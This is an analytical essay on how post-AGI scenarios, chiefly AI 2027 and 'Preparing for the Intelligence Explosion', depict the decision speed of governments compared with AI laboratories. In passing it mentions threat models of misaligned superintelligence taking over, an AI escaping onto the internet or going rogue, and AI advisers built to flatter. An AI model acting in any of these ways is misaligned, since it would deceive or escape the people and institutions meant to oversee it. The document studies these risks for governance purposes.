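# How post-AGI scenarios depict the decision tempo of governments and companies

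## What decision tempo is and how to read it in a scenario

Scenarios about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, tend to show laboratories moving much faster than the governments that supervise them. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a fictional company reaches a pace of one year of research per week in September 2027, but the White House sets up an Oversight Committee only in October, after a newspaper leak.

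The worry that rules will lag behind technology is older than these stories. Scholars of regulation call it the pacing problem, and *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, traces the idea to work by Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can become outdated in the meantime. For instance, some governments impose duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs.

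Decision tempo is the time an institution takes from learning of a problem to making a decision that binds someone. If a company keeps an agency in the dark for six months, the agency's decision may come late, but those months don't count toward its tempo. An order to switch off a model ends the interval, as does a company board's vote to delay a launch. A hearing or a worried speech doesn't, because nobody has to do anything as a result.

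Research speed is different from decision tempo, though the two are easy to confuse when a story presents them side by side. A company whose AI systems do a year of research in a week may still need two weeks of meetings to decide whether to release the result. A comparison of who decides faster should therefore match government officials with the company's executives, not with its AI systems.

### Stories, forecasts and plans

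A scenario is a dated story of one possible future. Unlike a forecast, it can't easily attach probabilities to outcomes. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project (the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*), points out that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so in the story it either happens or it doesn't. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth gaming out even when any one of them is improbable. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

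Some scenarios are also recommendations, which changes how to read a government's speed in them. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* for predictive accuracy and say that it is not a recommendation. The same group's later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks should happen rather than what it thinks will happen. If a president acts within a week in *AI 2027*, that is a claim about how presidents behave, whereas in *AI 2040* it is closer to a recommendation.

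Governments and think tanks often write several scenarios at once and decline to say which is most likely. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, built from six uncertainties such as how fast capabilities grow and how widely people adopt them. The scenarios leave out any UK government policy response so that officials can test their own policies against them. We therefore can't infer from the British state's inaction in a scenario how fast its writers think Whitehall is. CFG, a European think tank, started from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers, and reduced these to about ten scenarios. One question is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, establish a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI. The answer specifies whether they reach an agreement, but not how long they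 take.

### Progress per decision

The effect of a slow decision depends on how fast the laboratory is moving. The usual measure of that speed is the AI research progress multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it as the number of weeks a company would need without AI to learn as much as it does in one week with AI. The paper estimates a multiplier of 5 for an AI that can do the job of the best human coder, faster and cheaply, and 25 for one that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. For superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, the estimate is 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

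Multiply an institution's decision time by the progress multiplier and the result is progress per decision: how much research, at the old human pace, happens while the institution decides. Take an invented agency that needs 60 days to review a new model. With a multiplier of 1, 60 days of research go by. With a multiplier of 10 it is

60 days × 10 = 600 days,

or about twenty months of research at the old pace. Nothing about the agency has changed, and its staff work as hard as they did before. But to let only 60 old-pace days go by, it would now have to finish in six.

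At a multiplier of 2,000, the same review would span almost 330 years of research. This isn't a literal estimate, because the multiplier measures speed relative to human researchers, not how much is left to discover. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that their figure allows for shortages of computing power but not for diminishing returns, the tendency of discoveries to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

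*AI 2027* gives an example in which human researchers halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days until research reaches its limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten years, AI systems reach them after 18 to 37 days. Multiplying the 60-day review by 100 gives 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years of research, but the laboratory makes only five to ten years of progress, all of it well before the agency reports. At a multiplier of 10, the limits are six months to a year away, so the review could allow the full 600 days of progress, though gains would probably shrink as research neared the limits.

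Two more adjustments have opposite effects. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for roughly half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate. When the fictional company in *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 10, its overall progress is only about five times faster than normal, so a 60-day review lasts as long as about 300 days of normal progress. The multiplier may also rise while the agency deliberates. In the story it goes from 10 to 25 between June and August 2027, and a 60-day review in that period would span roughly 1,000 days of algorithmic research at the normal pace.

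Even a correct figure doesn't show that the delay does harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), trouble is possible when τ_AI, the interval between consequential new capabilities reaching deployment, is shorter than τ_response, the time needed to assess them and respond adequately. The paper adds that a shorter τ_AI may still cause no trouble, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or the developer may have to hold deployment back until further controls are ready. If the law forbids release until the review ends, most of those 600 days don't affect the public. They still matter inside the laboratory, where staff can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one.

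### Why an institution might stay slow

If the agency had an AI system as good as the laboratory's, drafting, legal research and summaries that took weeks would take minutes. At least four things could still delay the agency.

One is the law, where it sets a waiting period. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 calendar days ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges of very fast technological change, gives this rule as a possible reason why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. The rule can explain about half of that month at most, so something else was slow too. An AI could write the notice in a second, but the 15-day wait would remain unless somebody agreed to change the rule.

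People also need time to understand what they are deciding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the speed of human brains would limit good decision-making even with superintelligent advisers. This delay grows as the laboratory speeds up, since there is more to read. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what one AI system does in a day. Good summaries would help a lot, provided the reader can rely on them.

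The need for consent also slows decisions. Some decisions count only if particular people agree to them, as when a statute needs votes or a treaty needs signatures. AI would most obviously shorten the drafting of legislation, and it might also speed up bargaining if each side's AI agents could trade offers overnight. But faster drafting would not win over a senator who opposes a bill because it would close a plant in her state. Of the four causes of delay, the need for consent looks the most likely to persist, though it matters less for a single executive who can sign an order alone.

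The last is distrust of AI advice. An institution could save most of its time through delegation, which means letting AI systems make decisions or prepare them so fully that a human only has to approve them. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government needs to adopt AI soon, but warns that hasty adoption could leave it open to exploitation and undermine its ability to act independently. So an official who insists on checking the AI's work may be slow for a good reason. That reason is strongest when the decision is about whether the AI system itself is trustworthy, because its own advice can't settle that question, however capable it is. A good track record might reduce the distrust, which is roughly what happens inside the company in *AI 2027*.

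### Constraint or habit

When a scenario depicts a slow institution, the slowness may be a reasoned constraint, meaning the author gives a cause that would still hold if the institution had the same advanced AI as the laboratory. It may also be an unexamined habit, as when the author depicts a slow legislature, without stating a cause, because legislatures are slow now.

Many cases fall in between. Suppose a scenario attributes delay to a regulator's lack of technical staff. This is a real problem today (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes institutions that struggle to build technical capacity), but an AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work could do the work of those staff. The lack of staff therefore doesn't explain the delay unless the author also explains why the regulator has no access to such an AI. There may be a good reason, such as the company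 keeping its best model in-house or government purchasing taking a year. But that reason concerns who gets the technology rather than how fast officials decide, and it needs the same scrutiny.

It would be unfair to assume that an author chose a detail out of habit just because the scenario doesn't explain it. Nobody can justify every detail of a long story, and the AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario doesn't make clear which of its details the rest depends on. Reasons often appear in footnotes and supplements, so those are the places to check first.

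A stronger objection is that scenarios may be right to keep institutions slow. Institutions have lagged behind technology for as long as anyone has studied the matter, which is some evidence that they will continue to. But that record covers only institutions staffed entirely by people, and no laboratory in that period did a year of research in a week. An author who drops the historical pattern for the laboratory but keeps it for the legislature should explain why. The AI Futures Project similarly asks scenario writers to give explicit reasons when actors fail to do what their interests demand. That would include officials who badly need to move faster but don't use a tool they have for doing so.

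A scenario can also make institutions too fast. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would because of what the scenario calls "decisive action" by the American and Chinese governments. A reader who commented on the announcement objected that the story seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. When institutions move this fast, a reader can check what makes the decision-makers agree so soon and whether everything they need is ready by then. The AI Futures Project found a gap of this kind while drafting the scenario. It wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human coders, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist. It therefore added, earlier in the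 story, a crash programme to build that technology.

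## The argument that institutions will lag: "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that governments would be slow to respond, which a scenario can show without explaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could squeeze a century of technological progress into ten years or less, so people would face hard and sometimes irreversible decisions faster than they could think them through.

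### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by imagining that everything people discovered, invented and built between 1925 and 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, an aeroplane crosses the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Politics speeds up tenfold too, so the Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year.

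The compressed timeline leaves far less time for nuclear decisions. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, starts in October 1926, and the US bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

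Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations. He later wrote that if they had had to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is a guess about something that didn't happen, though few people were better placed to make it. Kennedy didn't doubt that the White House could have decided in a day, but he thought the decision would have been worse.

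None of this would matter if people's thoughts sped up along with everything else, because the president's 20 minutes would feel like more than three hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give a second version, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everybody is awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. Kennedy again has thirteen days, but he is awake for only about 22 hours of them.

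MacAskill took the idea further in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If a thousand years of progress arrived in a decade, he said, it would be like a medieval king having to go from bows and arrows to atomic weapons while still coming to terms with the discovery that he descended from monkeys.

These stories make the problem vivid, but nobody in the compressed 1928 has an AI adviser. In the future that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the technology that speeds up events could also help people respond to them.

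### Why they expect people to fall behind

The tenfold figure comes from comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little of the research, but it would account for most of the increase once AI matched human researchers.

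"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time, because returns diminish and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Its conservative case assumes that training runs can't grow any larger and that AI doesn't set off a cycle of self-improvement, yet effort still rises about ten-million-fold. That is far more than required, even after the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments. The paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down.

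The comparison somewhat favors AI, since it includes improvements in chips and software for AI but mostly just headcount for humans, who also get better tools every year. The forecast also depends on AI first matching human researchers. But the argument about institutions doesn't depend on the exact number. If technology moved five times faster and decisions stayed as slow as they are now, the gap would still be large.

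The speed-up would be uneven. Research that needs only thought or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would advance quickly, while drug development would lag because trials take time. Human thought, conversation and learning wouldn't speed up at all. Speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, so the two versions of the thought experiment are equivalent.

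MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the rigid schedules of many social and political institutions would slow decisions, as would the speed of human brains. The claim about brains is hard to dispute, but for the claim about schedules they give one example at this point in the paper, the FDA's 15-day notice for advisory meetings.

### The FDA's fifteen days

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the example tentatively in a footnote, and the FDA's records suggest that the rule explains little of the wait for the Pfizer-BioNTech meeting.

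Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020, according to *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines* (Fink, 2020), a set of slides by an FDA official. About the first week of the delay therefore passed before the agency had an application to review. The FDA announced the same day that a committee would meet on 10 December, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Schedules COVID-19 Vaccine Review for Dec. 10. 2020* (2020). It published the formal notice, *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020), on 27 November, 13 days before the meeting.

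For the meeting that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, the FDA gave less than the 15 days' notice its rules normally require, and it didn't need a new law to do so. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, allows shorter notice if the agency explains why, and the FDA explained that it wanted the committee to meet as soon as possible because of the pandemic. It gave the same explanation for Moderna's vaccine, in a Federal Register (2020) notice for a meeting on 17 December.

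The rule may have had some effect. The FDA shortened the Pfizer notice by only two days, and officials may plan around the customary two weeks even when they could ask for less. But the waiting period isn't a fixed limit on an agency's speed, because the agency can shorten it with a sentence of explanation.

FDA staff spent most of the 20 days between the application and the meeting working. According to Fink, they checked data from a trial of more than 43,000 people, verified Pfizer's analyses and ran their own. They also reviewed manufacturing information, revised the fact sheets for patients and doctors, and sent Pfizer several rounds of questions. AI that matched the agency's reviewers could do most of this in a day or two, if the agency trusted it.

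The meeting itself is harder to speed up. FDA regulations let the commissioner call such a hearing when he judges it to be in the public interest. Stephen Hahn, then the commissioner, said the discussion would help the public understand the data behind the decision, according to BioPharm International. Outside experts questioned the evidence in public, and millions of people then had to decide whether to take the vaccine. Skipping the meeting would have saved time but might have lost some of their trust. The next day, three weeks after the application, Hahn and Marks announced in *FDA Statement on Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee Meeting* that the agency would work rapidly towards issuing the authorisation.

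The COVID vaccines are a better example of a fixed limit. Before authorising a vaccine, the FDA wanted at least half of the trial's participants to have had two months of follow-up after their last dose. Fink explained that rare immune reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks. Even the cleverest reviewer can't observe in week one a side effect that starts in week five. The wait can be shortened only if the regulator accepts more risk, as the FDA could have done, or trusts a simulation, as a future regulator might.

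An AI regulator would face less of this kind of delay when testing a model in the laboratory, where it could run thousands of copies at once, than when studying how millions of people behave once they have the model.

### What superintelligent advisers could do

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that a society with superintelligence could ask it what to do. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, may take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as drug discovery, where searching by hand today achieves little if AI will soon do it far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

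Other problems may arise before AI can help solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that might have restored the old government. Some solutions are available only early on. The US and China might each promise now to share power and resources if they build superintelligence first, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of everything to a 20% chance of all of it. After one of them builds it, that country would no longer have a reason to make the deal.

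"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. The paper doesn't explain why, and elsewhere it gives reasons to expect the opposite. AI diplomats could find deals that human negotiators miss. Each side could also let its AI delegate reveal secrets in the negotiation, because the delegates would report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. Each country's politicians would still have to consent.

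The paper's point about terms of office is stronger. Politicians usually serve for years, and better advice doesn't bring the next election forward. Replacing a chief executive can take months. If AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a year, mostly the same people will be in charge at the end of that year as at the start.

Even when AI advisers exist, officials may not use them because of purchasing rules or worries about data privacy. Officials may also distrust the advice, or ignore whatever they find unappealing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could already listen to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. Better AI doesn't remove this cause of delay, because it comes from the officials themselves. Advisers built to flatter could make it worse, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies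 to decide early what character an AI adviser should have.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" recommends that governments act now to remove many of the obstacles to their use of AI. In March 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the US and UK couldn't easily use the most powerful public models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to waive or revise the rules responsible, sign confidentiality agreements with the developers and train staff in advance. They also suggest agreeing on a trigger point to mark the start of the intelligence explosion, for instance when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. "Intelligence explosion" is their name for a very rapid, sustained rise in AI capabilities.

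These proposals make sense only if institutions can get faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutions to lag if nobody prepares, so a scenario that cites them to support its depiction of a slow government should also show that nobody followed their advice.

### From slow people to slow decisions

That humans can't think faster doesn't by itself mean that they can't decide faster. Most of the time an institution takes over a decision isn't thinking time. Documents wait in queues, staff draft memos, and everybody tries to find a free afternoon. If people must spend a share *h* of the total time themselves, and AI cuts everything else to almost nothing, the largest possible speed-up is

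1 / *h*.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can run. For decisions to keep pace with technology moving ten times faster, the human steps can therefore take no more than a tenth of the original time. In the agency with the 60-day review, staff would have at most six days to read, argue and sign.

The Pfizer decision gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The FDA promised to publish background material at least two business days before the committee met, and the meeting lasted one day. If those three days were the only part that people had to do themselves, the 20 days between application and meeting could shrink almost sevenfold. That estimate is generous, because senior officials would want to check the AI's work, but it shows that decisions could be much faster even if people think no faster than they do now.

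The limit tightens as the number of decisions grows. If new weapons, treaties and scandals arrive ten times as often, a president with the same working day can give each one only a tenth as much attention, however good the briefings are. The short-waking-day version of the thought experiment illustrates this. A regulator can add staff or AI reviewers to handle more applications in parallel, but there is only one president, and a legislative majority must come from the same few hundred people each time.

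Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, suggested running Congress around the clock with members cycling in and out. MacAskill thought this could add working time but wouldn't get close to what was needed, and Wiblin conceded that even agreeing to this would probably take too long. Legislatures can move faster than usual, and sometimes pass emergency laws within weeks, but they can't treat everything as an emergency.

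Governments could also make some decisions in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreements on the use of space resources that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began. Governments would do the slow work of winning consent beforehand, and then someone would only need to confirm that the explosion had begun. In the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader objected that by the time anyone confirmed it, a dangerous AI might already have escaped onto the internet. So this approach works best when officials can detect the trigger early and easily.

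MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that firms might move quite quickly from human management to AI management, but he expects government to be much slower because of data privacy, procurement and doubts about the legitimacy of giving AI political power. This prediction is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that institutions will lag because people think slowly. Managers think no faster than civil servants, so if human thought were the limit, it would hold back companies and governments at the same point. The gap he predicts comes from how willing each is to delegate, and some authors imagine states that hand decisions to AI.

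Privacy and purchasing rules can change, as "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" recommends. Doubts about legitimacy are a much better reason for a government to stay slow, because voters may reasonably want the decision made by a person they can remove from office, even if an AI would make it sooner and better.

### Objections and a comparison

In the same forum discussion, the reader's main complaint was that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes people will be able to control superintelligence. If they can't, he argued, it takes over and the other challenges never arise, so the only sensible course is a global halt. Moorhouse replied that a problem can undermine all the others without deserving all the effort. A car crash on the way to the church would ruin a wedding, but nobody spends the whole wedding budget on car safety. The reader answered that the risk was less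 like a car crash than like one of the couple joining a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expected to be fatal.

That dispute depends on how likely a takeover is, which neither of them could settle in a comment thread. If the reader is right, the decision whether to stop matters far more than any other, and governments would have to make it without relying on the advice of the AI in question. Moorhouse's later reply was closer to this view than one might expect. He would most like a well-prepared society to keep making discoveries, but he would prefer an indefinite stop to a badly prepared society making a great many discoveries at once.

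On 80,000 Hours, MacAskill raised a different objection to his own view, that the world might slow AI down through many small restrictions, without a major treaty. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited twins, he caused a global outcry, China jailed him, and other scientists held back. Countries have also refrained from cloning humans for decades. MacAskill takes these cases to show that elites around the world often act alike even without a world government. But he expects pressure against such restrictions to build as the technology gets cheaper and more countries can use it. AI seems harder to hold back than cloning, because far more people would make money from it.

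Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had written about similar limits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, roughly the same tenfold rate. His list of what limits the returns to greater intelligence includes the speed of the physical world, the need for data and "constraints from humans", such as clinical trial rules, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. He thought such limits would slow progress at first, but that greater intelligence would make it possible to get around many of them over time.

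Amodei also used the COVID vaccines, but to show that regulators can be quick. They approved the vaccines in about nine months, far faster than usual, although he thought two would have been enough. He attributed much of the usual delay to drugs that barely work, since a small benefit takes a long trial to detect, while a treatment with a large, obvious effect gets approved sooner. An AI regulator could probably move just as fast on a plainly dangerous model. It would be slower with models that passed most of their tests and left officials unsure what the failures meant.

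## AI 2027 up to October 2027: the laboratory, the White House and Congress

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in general terms that institutions will lag, but a dated scenario has to specify how long the lag is. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a month after their paper, follows one American company and its dealings with the government almost month by month. Between January and September 2027, the company's AI systems go from tripling the pace of its research to multiplying it by fifty. The White House acts several times in those months, but Congress does not act until October, when a newspaper reports on a leaked memo.

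### The authors and their method

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2021 he published a rougher scenario that got many things wrong but anticipated sweeping American controls on chip exports. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who specialises in forecasting chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text in a livelier style. The biographies on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mention no government jobs, so the authors probably know AI laboratories better than the White House.

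Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They trust the part up to the end of 2026 much more than the rest, because it extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, which makes events much harder to predict. They think events that year could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than depicted.

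That range, from five times slower to five times faster, greatly changes how the government looks. At the slower pace, the nine months from January to October 2027 would last until October 2030, with a presidential election in the middle and time for Congress to pass ordinary laws. At the faster pace, they would be over in less than two months, and the President might not get much further than a first briefing. Congress therefore looks slow in the story partly because of the pace of research that AI 2027 assumes.

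AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind it, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, stands in for several real firms. OpenBrain's successive models are Agent-1 to Agent-4.

### The tabletop exercises

About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main characters and decide what to do as events unfold, informed the scenario. According to *About Us*, the AI Futures Project has run more than 30 of these games, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human coders and China has stolen a copy.

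The AI Futures Project's *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* lists the US President, China and the company's chief executive as example roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people, including people playing the President and his Chief of Staff. Adler, who also commented on drafts of AI 2027, played the AI and rolled dice to find out what it valued. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in the scenario.

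At most eight such rounds fit into four hours. If a round stands for three months, each minute of play stands for about three days, and a month passes while the President talks to his Chief of Staff for ten minutes. The player can't sign an order and look at the result two days later. The games can therefore give the authors a sense of what people choose when they play the President, but not of how long a real President would take to decide.

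A game master also has to decide on the spot what follows from each move. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player in an AI Futures game that lasted more than six hours complains that the game master's quick, improvised rulings limited the simulation. If a player asks Congress for an emergency law, the game master may simply guess how soon it passes.

The players affect what governments do. The AI Futures Project reports that governments are "asleep at the wheel" in some games and cede power to the leading company, which suggests that they are more alert in others. But the games start in April 2027, so they can't test the scenario's quiet early months. The group considers major government intervention unlikely before anyone has built an automated research engineer, but gives no reason for this on the same page.

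### Two clocks

The company's clock is the progress multiplier, *m*. Because it leaves out computing power, overall progress runs at only about

(*m* + 1) / 2

times its normal speed. For June this gives 5.5 rather than the story's 5, and for March 2.5, where the AI Futures Project has roughly 2, so the estimates in the table are slightly generous to the company.

| Month | Multiplier | Overall speed | Inside OpenBrain | What governments do |
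|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Uses Agent-1 for its own research | No step in the story |
| Late 2026 | no new figure | | Releases a cheaper version of Agent-1 | The Defense Department begins to buy more from OpenBrain, slowly |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | Keeps Agent-2 in-house | A few dozen officials know what Agent-2 can do |
| February | no new figure | | Briefs officials, then loses Agent-2 to Chinese spies | The President sets aside nationalisation, adds security terms to the contract and, after the theft, orders cyberattacks on DeepCent |
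| March | 4 | 2.5 | Builds Agent-3 | No new step |
| April | no new figure | | Tests whether Agent-3 is honest | No new step |
| May | no new figure | | Keeps Agent-3 in-house | The defence contract requires security clearances within two months |
| June | 10 | 5.5 | Most of its human staff can no longer contribute | No new step |
| July | no new figure | | Announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini | Rivals ask for regulation and fail |
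| August | 25 | 13 | Restricts its internet connections on government orders | The White House tightens chip exports, wiretaps staff and draws up contingency plans |
| September | 50 | 25.5 | Safety team asks leaders to shelve Agent-4 | No new step |
| October | no new figure | | Someone leaks the safety memo | Congress issues subpoenas and the White House sets up the Oversight Committee |

AI 2027 is divided into monthly chapters, so a reader can't tell whether an order took two days or four weeks. But the White House takes its main steps every two or three months, in February, May, August and October.

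The amount of research OpenBrain does between those steps grows rapidly. If each multiplier holds until the next one appears, OpenBrain does 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 months of algorithmic research at the old pace from February to April, 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 months from May to July, and 25 + 50 = 75 months in August and September alone. With computing power included, the three intervals amount to about 7, 13.5 and 38.5 months of normal progress. The administration acts about as often in the autumn as it did in the spring, but each time it has far more progress to catch up on.

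### The clearance deadline and the month of October

In May the White House is content with how OpenBrain guards its models, but it worries about algorithmic secrets, many of which an employee could simply repeat at a party. The company's defence contract therefore requires everyone who works on its models to hold a security clearance within two months. If the two months begin in early May, progress per decision is

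30 days × 4 + 30 days × 10 = 420 days,

or about fourteen months of algorithmic research. With computing power included, it is about 240 days of normal progress. The true figures may be higher, since the multiplier was probably already rising in May.

The two months are the time OpenBrain gets to comply with the requirement, which binds the company as soon as it is in the contract, so they aren't strictly part of the government's decision tempo. The government's own delay came earlier, in the roughly three months between China's theft of Agent-2 in February and the clearance rule, though the White House put military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team in the meantime.

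Two months is quick for background checks on so many people, but in the story most of the clearances arrive in time. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their roles or their jobs, the last group because managers fear they might become whistleblowers. One spy passes the vetting, keeps access and sends algorithmic secrets to Beijing until the wiretaps of August. A faster deadline wouldn't have caught this person.

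October costs far more time. At a multiplier of 50, a month is

30 days × 50 = 1,500 days,

about four years of algorithmic research, or about two years of normal progress once computing power is included. OpenBrain probably doesn't get all of it, because it expects to reach the limits of Agent-4's design soon. But in that month every weekend the White House spends on the wording of an announcement lets through 100 days of research at the old pace.

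The White House therefore needs a way to act quickly, and its defence contract with OpenBrain provides one. According to a footnote in AI 2027, the administration creates the Oversight Committee by amending this contract, which it signed in 2026. Company leaders and several government employees sit on the committee and manage the company jointly. No law is necessary, since OpenBrain only has to agree to new terms with its most important customer.

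### The President, Congress and the allies

The executive branch acts quickly throughout, at least when somebody brings it a problem. In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Defence officials are impressed by its hacking, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. First place always goes to the current crisis, such as a war in the Middle East. An AI adviser might shorten the briefings on that crisis, but the President would still have to deal with it.

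The same month, a staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising the company. The President's advisers from the tech industry tell him that nationalisation would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and he settles for new security terms. He decides within weeks, so slowness does not explain the limited response, and a faster memo from the same advisers would probably have led to the same answer.

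By August officials are preparing for a much worse situation. They consider using the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry, to seize trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese datacentres, and a smaller group prepares for an AI that goes rogue. Plans like these make later decisions faster, because lawyers and generals have already done much of the work.

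Congress has no visible part in these events. In a single footnote, the AI Futures Project explains why neither Congress nor the courts can stop OpenBrain: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." The last reason matters most. The footnotes also list the people who know about the company's best model in January 2027, and the 50 government officials among them all come from the White House and executive agencies. Legislators can't react to a model they haven't heard of, so those months aren't evidence of how quickly they make decisions.

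From July, ignorance is a weaker excuse for inaction by Congress, because OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators have had a week with the model and found that, after some retraining, it can guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon. Among Americans, 60% disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. Yet AI 2027 mentions no action by Congress in July, August or September. In those three months OpenBrain does 10 + 25 + 50 = 85 months of research at the old pace, about seven years.

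Economic pressure on legislators is modest. Even in October, unemployment is only one percentage point higher than a year earlier. Congress may also have passed some legislation that the scenario doesn't describe. In August the White House placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance, and new programmes of that kind would normally need money from Congress. If Congress did approve the money within weeks, it can act quite fast on a matter it understands.

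In October, after the New York Times publishes the leak, Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain's executives and members of its alignment team, the researchers who try to give its AI the intended goals. Subpoenas oblige people to testify or hand over documents, so on this narrow matter Congress goes from learning of a problem to making a binding decision within a month. Many legislators, especially in the opposition, now want to stop AI altogether, but a law to do so would need a majority and probably the President's signature.

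America's allies are worse informed than Congress. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute doesn't see Agent-3. The EU is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. In August the White House gives the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, limited access to some copies of Agent-3. By October OpenBrain has Agent-4. When the allies find out how little they knew, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The allies respond quickly, but they have no authority over OpenBrain, a company in San Francisco.

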